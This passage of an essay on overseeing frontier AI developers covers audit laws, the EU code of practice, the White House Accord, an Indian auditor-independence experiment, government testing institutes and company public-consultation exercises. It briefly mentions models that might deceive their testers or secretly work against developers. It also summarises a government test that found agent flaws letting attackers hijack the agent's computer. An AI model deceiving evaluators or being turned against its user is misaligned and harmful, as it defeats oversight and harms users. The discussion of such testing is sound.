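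The new version would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

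Industry groups would rather have one national rule. In a debate covered by *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that conflicting state requirements are especially costly for small businesses. That argument is weaker for frontier audits, because Illinois requires them only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But a large developer could reasonably object to paying for several audits of the same controls.

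### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them but does not require every evaluator to come from outside the company. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses cannot use the code to show that it complies with the Act and has to do so in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

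That chapter requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model in addition to the developer's own staff, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the full process. It can also go ahead without one if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

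The second exception is understandable, since qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer might use it too readily. An evaluator might turn down the work because the developer offered too little time or access, and the developer could then report that it had found nobody suitable. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, would have to check what the developer had offered.

Results go mainly to the AI Office, in a report on the model that includes outside evaluators' findings where available. The public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and otherwise relies on the AI Office to review the evidence.

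Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers began to apply in August 2026. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, so the developer does not choose the reviewer. This power is reserved for cases where the developer's information is insufficient or the Commission suspects a systemic risk, and most models will probably never face such an evaluation.

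### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

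The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It creates no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will instead meet to agree on standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes part of the deal as "police yourselves".

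None of the four commitments requires a company to publish an auditor's findings. If an auditor reported that a company's monitoring had failed, the board committee would be responsible for fixing it, but outsiders might never learn of the failure.

The accord adds little for Anthropic and OpenAI, since both already had board safety committees and were preparing to admit outside evaluators. It could have more effect on the other signatories, which have now made a public promise that reporters and lawmakers can ask about. The signatories also concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops. They will find it harder to argue later that outside audits are impractical.

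### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best experimental evidence on auditors' independence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state's pollution control board. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed the board's certification and could lose it for false reporting, which is the same basic safeguard the FRONTIER Act applies to its licensed verifiers.

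The four economists ran a two-year experiment with the board on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the experiment changed four things:

1. A lottery decided which auditor went to which factory.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the factory.
3. A second team went back to a random sample of the factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
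4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors knew what reading their clients needed to pass.

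Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Their more honest reports led the factories to cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The experiment introduced the changes as a package, so its results don't show exactly how much each one contributed. This matters for AI because outside evaluations of AI companies have only some of the same safeguards. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, which removes one of the pressures on Gujarat's auditors. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose which evaluators to admit, and nobody routinely sends a second team to repeat METR's work.

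Several features of the experiment have no close parallel at a frontier developer. An engineer can compare a smoke reading with a legal limit, and another engineer can repeat the reading the next week. Whether a model might secretly work against its developer is a matter of judgment on which honest experts disagree. Random checks would work best for simpler questions, such as how often a safeguard blocks dangerous requests or whether monitoring was on during a test. A second team could answer those using the same model version and records.

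Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do roughly the same job. Only a few organisations can assess a frontier model in depth, and they specialise. A lottery would have to choose among evaluators with the right skills, since biologists, for example, could not usefully audit a company's monitoring software. For some risks there may be only one or two suitable evaluators. Developers would also have to give sensitive information to evaluators they had not picked, so the state would need to vet everyone on the list.

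Another difference is that the Gujarat reports went to a regulator that could punish factories and order them to close, so an honest report had consequences. The White House Accord has no such regulator. Even a perfectly honest auditor who reports only to the company's board may have much less effect than Gujarat's auditors did.

Despite these differences, the main lesson probably carries over, because the pressure on the auditor is so similar. Suppose five licensed verifiers serve six developers, and one verifier is known to be lenient. If the developers choose their own verifiers, the lenient one could win all six contracts, and the other four would have to relax their standards or leave the market. If a lottery assigns the verifiers, the lenient one gets about one contract in five and gains nothing from its reputation. Licensing alone would not prevent the first outcome, since Gujarat's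 auditors also had official approval.

The existing laws could adopt much of this design fairly easily. Illinois already requires an annual audit, so the state could collect the fees, assign the auditors and order repeat checks on a sample of their findings. The FRONTIER Act would require a government watchdog to report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. Those reports would help Congress notice a lack of independence, but assigning auditors would give them less reason to please the developer in the first place.

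### Testing by government institutes

Governments can also test models themselves. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the United States set up its own in the Department of Commerce. They are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively. Neither government set up its institute as a licensing authority with the power to stop a release. Developers have instead agreed to give the institutes early access to models, as Anthropic did for the joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

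Unlike private evaluators, government testers do not need a developer's money, and they can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators may not lawfully hold. They can also find serious problems quickly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that the American centre found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take over the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

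OpenAI had good reason to repair those flaws, because they threatened its own customers and were easy to fix. It is less clear what would happen if a government tester advised a developer to hold back a flagship model for three months. Without a law requiring the developer to comply, the institute could only try to persuade it, publish the findings if their agreement allowed, or alert other parts of the government.

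A government institute's access to models can also depend on other governments. The United States blocked early British access to new models and lifted the block only in October 2026. Britain's testers had the skills to examine those models, but most leading developers are American, so the US government could keep a close ally from testing a model before its release. The block also shows that public funding does not make a reviewer independent of politics. A government may want its own companies to move fast, or may use access to their models to bargain with other countries.

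### An industry regulator or an international one

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly been planning a standards body for the AI industry. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private nonprofit funded mainly by fees and other payments from its members. It writes rules, inspects firms, fines them and can expel them.

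The comparison is attractive because FINRA can hire specialists at industry salaries and change its rules faster than Congress can pass a law. But much of its authority comes from the government. Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI company could leave a purely voluntary body if it disliked a ruling.

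A self-regulatory body can also miss problems outside its remit. Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades while he ran one of the largest frauds in history, largely through an advisory business that FINRA said it had no authority to inspect. A self-regulatory body for AI that examined only public releases would similarly miss problems with models that companies use internally.

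Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the White House Accord "a significant positive step" but has objected to the planned joint body. Under the accord, Meta chooses its own auditor, whereas the joint body could hold it to standards written by three of its strongest competitors. Those standards might require tests that only the richest developers can afford, or restrict the publication of model weights, which some companies rely on to compete. The founders could reduce these risks by giving outsiders a majority on the board and publishing the reasons for each rule. They would also need to be careful about competition law, because an agreement among rivals to delay their products can be illegal even if its purpose is safety.

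An American industry body would have no authority over developers in China or elsewhere. In October 2026, about 400 scientists signed a letter calling for an international body. Such a body could apply the same rules to rival countries, which would weaken the excuse that a developer's caution only lets a foreign one take the lead. But every participating government would have to let the body's inspectors into some of its country's most valuable and secret facilities.

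The closest existing precedent is probably the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They can weigh uranium and seal containers, but an AI model's weights are a file that someone can copy without anything going missing. AI inspectors would therefore have to watch the large computing centres where training takes place and rely on what their hosts tell them for much of the rest. Governments might find it easier to begin by sharing incident reports and test methods, which would reveal fewer secrets than an inspection.

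## How companies have asked the public

AI companies have asked ordinary people questions through online votes, weekend discussions, interviews and surveys. Most of the questions are about how a chatbot should behave, such as whether it should remember old conversations or take sides in politics. The companies have usually published the answers but have named few changes they made as a result.

### A constitution by public vote

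Anthropic trains Claude partly with a method called Constitutional AI. The company writes a constitution, which is a list of principles, and a model uses it to decide which of two draft answers is better. Further training then makes the better kind of answer more likely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this method is better than the older one of training on the opaque choices of paid workers, because anyone can read and debate the principles.

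In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that promotes public input into AI, asked a group of Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because the survey company did not track it. They also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, though AI may well affect them too, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

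The process had five steps:

1. The researchers wrote 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements in Polis, an open-source platform for large online discussions. After at least 30 votes, they could add statements of their own.
3. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant. This reduced 1,127 statements to 275.
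4. Polis scored the remaining statements, and the researchers kept those with the highest scores.
5. The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for instance, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Participants cast 38,252 votes. The paper's numbers are slightly inconsistent, since its two opinion groups contain 1,094 people rather than 1,002, but the difference is too small to affect the main findings.

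The moderators had more influence than their title suggests. They removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. That was reasonable in 2023, but an AI agent with access to email could now report illegal activity, and nobody knows how the participants would have voted on the statement.

### How Polis picks the winners

Polis ranks statements by a measure called group-aware consensus, which rewards agreement across groups that usually disagree. It finds the groups from the votes alone, without using anyone's age, race or party. A statistical technique called principal component analysis places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, and k-means clustering then divides the map into groups. Anthropic's exercise produced two groups, one of 708 people and one of 386.

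Polis then estimates what share of each group agrees with a statement, and multiplies the shares together. It smooths each share by adding one imaginary vote in favour and one against, so that a statement with only three votes cannot get a perfect score. For two groups, the formula is:

score = (agree<sub>1</sub> + 1) / (votes<sub>1</sub> + 2) × (agree<sub>2</sub> + 1) / (votes<sub>2</sub> + 2)

Suppose a group of 900 people and a group of 100 vote on two proposed principles. The large group loves the first, but the small group rejects it. The second is a compromise that most people in both groups accept.

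| | Group of 900 | Group of 100 | Overall support | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority favourite | 810 agree (90%) | 10 agree (10%) | 82% | 811/902 × 11/102 | about 0.10 |
| Compromise | 540 agree (60%) | 60 agree (60%) | 60% | 541/902 × 61/102 | about 0.36 |

An ordinary vote would choose the majority favourite by 22 percentage points, but Polis, using the same opinions, gives the compromise more than three times the favourite's score. Whoever chooses the scoring rule therefore decides which of the two wins.

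The rule protects the small group but doesn't give it a veto. A principle supported by 95% of the large group and 40% of the small one would score about 0.38, slightly more than the compromise, even though most of the small group doesn't support it. A company that wanted stronger protection could rank each principle by its support in the group where that support is lowest, and the compromise would then win.

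Anthropic and its partner required each statement to score at least 0.723, where the score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. At least 72% of each group therefore had to agree, or about 85% of each if the two groups agreed equally. A principle could have the support of three-quarters of all participants and still fail, so the process was stricter than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests when it describes a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants choose would govern everyone. But the paper's criticism does apply to minorities who don't vote as a bloc. If 30 participants used wheelchairs and were spread across both groups, their votes would barely change either share. The public constitution did ask for answers that suit people with disabilities, but only because large majorities of everyone else wanted that too.

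The researchers set the bar at 0.723 because it yielded 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This made the two lists easier to compare and the training more likely to work. It also meant that the length of the company's list determined how much agreement the public's ideas needed.

Selecting statements by broad agreement favours uncontroversial ideas. The median statement scored 0.70, so participants agreed on most statements, but the lowest score was 0.04. The divisive statements dropped out, although a company arguably needs public guidance most on those questions. The researchers also left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict, and they acknowledge that such choices need much more human input.

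### What became of the public's principles

The final list had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own constitution, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). Huang and colleagues found that about half the concepts appeared in both. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and answers that are easy to understand. It mostly described what a good answer looks like, while Anthropic's more often described what to avoid.

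The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed almost identically in general knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. People who compared the two models' answers found them about equally helpful. They preferred Anthropic's model for harmlessness by a small margin, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons, which was only just statistically significant.

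On questions from American opinion surveys, the public's model matched the answers of Americans across the political spectrum less closely than Anthropic's model did, by two to three percentage points. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions, since people had asked for impartiality. But it was more willing to answer factual questions that some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while Anthropic's model refused to answer.

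The experiment showed that a company can train a working model on a constitution based on a public vote. It is weaker evidence that the model's behavior reflected the public's choices, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

The public's model remained an experiment, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported adding a principle about respect for disability rights that came from this research. One new principle out of the public's 75 is a small result, though about half of the public's concepts were already in Anthropic's constitution.

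Anthropic did not repeat the vote for the constitution it published in January 2026. This long document explains the company's reasons to the model as well as listing rules, and it gives high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI. Anthropic says it asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback while writing it, but the announcement did not mention a representative sample of the public. A thousand people can vote on a one-sentence principle much more easily than on a long argument about how values fit together, but Anthropic could still have asked the public about the main choices.

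### OpenAI: from grants to rankings

OpenAI began in May 2023, when its nonprofit announced ten grants of $100,000 each for outside teams to experiment with democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law" (OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023)). Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

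The winners tried different approaches. OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs*, a collection of their code and reports, includes a project that built "case law" for AI policy and another that sought out underserved groups. Other teams built tools for video discussions or worked out mathematical guarantees that a short list of statements would represent a whole population. VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR* reported that the teams found that opinions could change from one day to the next, people without good internet access were hard to reach, and polarised groups were hard to reconcile.

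One team, Collective Dialogues, studied what makes people trust such a process. According to Rappler, a Philippine news site that worked on one of the ten projects, the team found that people had more confidence in a process that combined AI with human steps, such as experts editing the draft rules or a final vote. In the team's project, 85% of participants supported a clause requiring the chosen policy to be updated regularly. Participants also became more likely to think that the public could help guide AI.

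The grants produced prototypes rather than rules for ChatGPT. OpenAI later said it was designing a complete process for collecting outside views and using them to train its models. By February 2025 it had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and in August it published a full study.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's preferences with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English, which excluded most of the world's population. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking, but did not comment on the Model Spec itself.

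OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The study's discussion of its limits suggests that this figure counts pairs of answers, in which case choosing at random would produce 50% agreement. Some of the agreement may also have come from the model's earlier training on human preferences rather than from the Model Spec. The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

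OpenAI tried two methods of turning these disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, proposed changes and tested whether they would bring the Model Spec closer to people's rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed subtler points, for example that participants would want the model to recognise indirect hints of suicidal intent. But a researcher cannot read the views of a million people, so the AI method would become more attractive as such studies grew. OpenAI worries that people may find a largely automated process hard to understand and therefore less legitimate.

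OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants. Internal reviewers assessed them against safety policy, planned products and practical limits as well as public opinion. Proposals about rules higher in OpenAI's hierarchy were less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the rules that bind the model most firmly. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI changed its rules on political content for a broad audience, but did not adopt proposals on political content tailored to particular groups or on erotica for adults.

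The study's influence was tested less than two months later, when Altman announced the "adult mode" for erotica that OpenAI's well-being council opposed and the company eventually shelved. The study could not have settled that dispute, because participants had judged each answer on its own. OpenAI says, for example, that they considered erotica without thinking about children's safety or emotional reliance, which were the council's two main objections. Participants might have answered differently if they had been told about those risks first.

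### Meta's weekend forums

Meta's Community Forums give people that chance. They use a method called Deliberative Polling, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs for the company. Participants answer a survey, read or watch briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal, and discuss it in groups of eight to ten. An automated moderator manages the queue of speakers and encourages quiet people to talk. The groups agree on questions for a panel of experts, and at the end everyone answers the survey again. Meta started with a pilot on climate misinformation in 2022 and has since held three forums on AI, according to Meta:

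| Date | Countries | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Principles for chatbots |
| October 2024 | India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa | 887 | Personalised AI agents |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | What agents should do, and with what safeguards |

The 2023 forum shows how much discussion can change people's views. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 38 proposals. Before the weekend, 34% of the American participants wanted a chatbot to disclose that it was a bot every time it answered. Afterwards only 19% did, and more preferred a notice at registration or an occasional reminder. The share of Americans who opposed letting a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user rose from 36% to 52%, and opposition also rose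 in the other three countries. Between 78% and 88% of participants in each country supported the use of past conversations if the chatbot told users and let them delete their history.

After the discussions, 62% of American participants wanted a chatbot to draw on the perspectives of the user's national organisations unless those organisations' views violated human rights or marginalised some groups. Only 39% wanted it to do so regardless. Among German participants, the figures were 70% and 30%.

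The sample was good but not as representative as the report claims. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people from its panels, and roughly a third were interested in taking part. Stanford invited 3,974 of them, and 39% came. The researchers weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and concluded that the results apply to each country's general population. But people who are willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from the rest of the population in ways that weighting can't correct.

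A control group of 1,108 people answered both surveys without joining the discussions. Their answers help show whether opinions would have changed anyway, for instance because of news events. However, 74% of those assigned to the control group finished the second survey, almost twice the attendance rate at the forum, so the two groups may have differed in commitment as well as in what they had heard.

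After the weekend, more participants in every country thought AI had a positive effect. The share rose from 66% to 75% in Spain and from 50% to 54% in the United States. An outside committee vetted the briefing materials, so there is no reason to think Meta used them to advertise. But a company that pays for a forum can gain goodwill even if it ignores every recommendation.

Meta's use of the answers is harder to establish. When Meta released the 2023 results, Broxmeyer (2024) wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that it was sharing them so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit too. Meta promises regular updates on how each forum affects its decisions. As of March 2026, it gave one specific example, a "mute assist" tool for its virtual reality platform, which came from a forum about bullying rather than one about AI. Meta's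 *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that people supported agents that remember earlier conversations, as long as users stay in control, but doesn't name a product that Meta changed as a result. The finding also suited Meta's existing plans to build more personalised AI.

Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined the 2025 forum. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants were comfortable with agents that do repetitive, low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more willing to let an agent handle medical and financial tasks if it protected their privacy and needed their approval before the final step. Academics and nonprofits, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing materials. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* announced another forum for 2026, with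 more companies. A shared forum makes it harder for one company to tailor the questions to its own plans, but no single company is responsible for acting on the answers.

The Collective Intelligence Project ran a related survey as part of its Global Dialogues, a series in which it asks people around the world about AI. This round examined how far people would trust agents and what they would trade for convenience (Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*). The group wants the results to influence important decisions, which it says are now "being made by default" (Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*). But it doesn't build frontier models, so it depends on companies or governments to act on the results.

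### 80,000 interviews and 52,000 survey responses

Anthropic's exercises have become much larger. In one week of December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, asking set questions and adapting its follow-ups to the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude also sorted the interviews into categories and picked out representative quotes, which human reviewers then checked for personal details.

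The most common hope was to do better work (19%), followed by personal growth (14%) and help managing daily life (14%). Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked why it mattered, they said they wanted more time with their families. The most common worry was that AI is unreliable (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%).

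These people chose to use Claude and then chose to be interviewed, so their answers can't represent the public. At about the same time, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic, including people who never use AI, and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic (2026) reports that 64% were worried about job losses. The figure was 54% among people who used AI at work every day and 70% among those who never used it. A company that hears only from its customers will therefore underestimate how worried other people are.

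The survey, which an AI company paid for, also asked whom Americans trusted to decide how AI is developed and used. Only 15% trusted AI companies, compared with 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts, the highest share. Seventy-one percent, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI.

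Respondents could choose up to three measures to ensure that AI benefits humanity. Legal liability for companies came first (47%), followed by putting safety before growth (44%), independent watchdogs with real power (29%) and slowing development for safety (27%). The 73% who did not choose a slowdown may include people who supported one but preferred three other measures.

Anthropic published the results of both exercises soon after running them, in March and June 2026, and named no model change that had resulted from either. It says only that what it learns from the interviews will "help shape how we build Claude". The interview results appeared about two months after the new constitution. Anthropic mentioned its survey findings alongside its policy proposals, which include mandatory independent testing and government power to block dangerous models, but it had not asked respondents about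 those proposals in detail.

### Is asking the public a form of oversight?

The Collective Intelligence Project argued that written principles make AI more accessible to "democratic oversight" (*CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* goes further and says that methods such as collective alignment help to "keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how it behaves.

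A constitution or Model Spec affects millions of conversations, and once a company has published one, outsiders can point out where a model breaks it. If the company also publishes what people asked for, outsiders can see which requests it refused. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for releasing much of their data, which lets researchers check whether the companies interpreted the public's answers fairly.

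But participants in these exercises had less power than even a weak ethics board, whose members can at least ask for documents, meet again and resign in protest. The companies or their partners chose the subject, wrote most of the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Nobody invited the participants back to judge whether the company had listened.

None of these exercises asked people whether a company should train or release a particular model. Some came close by asking about features. Participants in Meta's 2023 forum discussed whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with chatbots, and those in the 2025 forum considered which tasks an agent should take on. OpenAI heard participants' views on erotica before Altman announced adult mode, but those views do not seem to have determined either the announcement or the later retreat.

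Anthropic's question about slowing development comes closest to a decision about training, but it was about the whole industry and didn't commit the company to anything. Large surveys are also slow. YouGov finished the interviews for this one on December 11, 2025, and Anthropic published the results six months later, which is enough time for a developer to train and release a new model.

Companies have understandable reasons not to ask the public about particular releases. The evidence is often secret, asking would tell competitors about the model, and most people have never interpreted a test of biological or cyber capabilities. Companies could avoid these problems by asking about general limits in advance. For example, a forum like Meta's could spend a weekend on the company's safety framework and discuss how certain the company should be that its safeguards work before it releases a model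 that could help with a cyberattack. Participants wouldn't need to see secret results. The company could promise to answer each recommendation publicly within 60 days, as Meta already does for the Oversight Board. An outside evaluator could later check whether a new model stayed within the limits the company had accepted.

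## Who decides which perspectives count

A company that consults the public must first decide who counts as the public. Anyone who appoints a trustee, a safety committee or an auditor makes a similar choice. People have proposed leaving that choice to experts, everyone the decision affects, elected governments, or the company itself. Each proposal has a serious argument behind it, and separating questions of fact from questions of value makes the arguments easier to judge.

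### How likely is harm, and how much is too much?

Suppose testers estimate that a new model has a one-in-1,000 chance of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people. On average, that is one death. Whether the chance is really one in 1,000 or closer to one in 100 is a question of fact, even if nobody can answer it precisely, but deciding whether the model's benefits justify the risk requires a value judgment.

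Two experts who agree on every number could still disagree about the release, because it also matters who bears the risk. Customers who accepted the risk in return for a useful product are in a different position from hospital patients who have never heard of the company.

Public statements often mix predictions with value judgments, as Christiano did when he warned that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His research qualifies him to judge where the industry is heading but gives him no special authority on how much risk other people should accept. He also admits his forecast is very uncertain, since full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years.

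The separation is never perfect, because testers have to decide how much evidence is enough to call a model dangerous, and that depends on whether they think a false alarm or a missed danger would be worse. But they can publish their threshold so that others can object to it.

### Let experts choose

The case for experts runs as follows:

1. The worst risks of frontier models, such as help with biological weapons or a model that deceives its testers, are technical.
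2. People without technical training often misjudge such risks.
3. Whoever judges a risk best should decide what to do about it.
4. Experts should therefore choose the overseers, mostly from among themselves.

The first two premises are fairly strong, but the third moves from a question of fact to a question of value. A biologist can estimate much better than a bus driver how much a model would help a poisoner, but her expertise doesn't make her a better judge of how much danger his family should accept so that a company can launch its product in March.

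Experts may also have something to gain. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares how the governments of the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted their citizens about AI, observes that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it. It adds that many of these experts work for the major suppliers or have ties to them.

Supporters of this answer can reply by giving up the third premise. Experts would estimate the risks and check the safeguards, while someone else decided how much risk to allow. Engineers work this way when they certify that a bridge meets a safety margin set by law. It's a good reply, but it leaves open who should decide how much risk to allow.

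Reliance on experts could also turn into reliance on AI, since evaluators already use models to read their evidence. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the introduction to a research collection, notes that expert and AI decision-making share the same appeal, the promise of efficient results based on evidence. But AI can make a decision harder to understand and challenge.

### Give everyone affected a say

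The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are subject to forces they can hardly control. The political theorists Fung and Gray point out that many theories of democracy start with a fixed group of citizens in a fixed territory. The all-affected principle instead starts with the decision and includes whoever it affects.

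For frontier AI, the difference is large. Suppose a company in San Francisco releases a model that replaces a clerk in Manila and helps criminals attack a hospital in Nairobi. If everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, the clerk and the hospital's patients should have had a say in the release, although none of them can vote in California.

Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argued that who is affected by a decision depends on what is decided. If the company releases the model, the patients in Nairobi suffer. If it delays, they are safe, but patients elsewhere may wait longer for a drug the model would have helped discover. Nobody can limit the vote to the people actually affected, because the outcome determines who they are. Goodin concluded that the principle must include everyone who might be affected. For an important decision,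 that could be nearly everyone in the world.

In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) argued that an ideal democracy could do without limits on who votes, but would still need limits on what people vote on.

*Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the narrower version, which covers only people who are actually affected. It also examines how to specify the options. That matters here because a company could put only "release now" and "release next month" to a vote, and people who would be affected only by a permanent halt would then have no claim to take part.

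A deeper objection is that the principle rests on a misunderstanding of democracy. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues that democracy is about people acting together, and that not everyone with interests can act. For instance, a baby has interests but can't vote. On this view, a group may run its own affairs as long as it does not harm outsiders. The patients in Nairobi would then need protection from the company rather than a vote on its plans. But the argument has an exception for unavoidable injuries, and frontier AI may well be such a case, because no developer can promise that its model will never contribute to an attack, and a delay can hurt people too.

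Defenders of the principle can also reply that having a say doesn't require having an equal vote. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, compare several ways to weight votes. In one, a person's vote counts for more if the decision affects her more. In another, everyone has the same total voting power and can spread it over many decisions. Given 100 points for ten decisions, the clerk in Manila might put 80 toward the rules for automating office work and none toward those for image generators. The first system needs an official to measure how much each decision affects each person, while the second lets people judge that for themselves.

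Neither system makes anyone better at estimating risk. The clerk has a strong claim to help decide how much disruption is acceptable, but having a stake does not equip her to judge whether a model can deceive its testers. It would be a mistake to apply the principle so that the people with the most to lose also settle that technical question.

The all-affected principle also seems to require giving future generations a say, though they cannot vote. Tännsjö denies this in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, arguing that we cannot affect people who live several generations after us. That would make the principle easier to apply, but it will seem odd to anyone who fears that AI could end human history.

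### Leave it to elected governments

Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, asks who decides under the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, and finds that the document's answer is Anthropic. A team in San Francisco determined the values of a model that people use in dozens of countries. Abiri accepts that the company took the task seriously and published the result, but he argues that transparency is not the same as democratic authorisation. His view supports an argument with three premises:

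1. A company that sets the rules for a widely used AI model exercises a kind of public power.
2. Public power is legitimate only if the people who live under it have authorised it.
3. Only elected governments have that authorisation.

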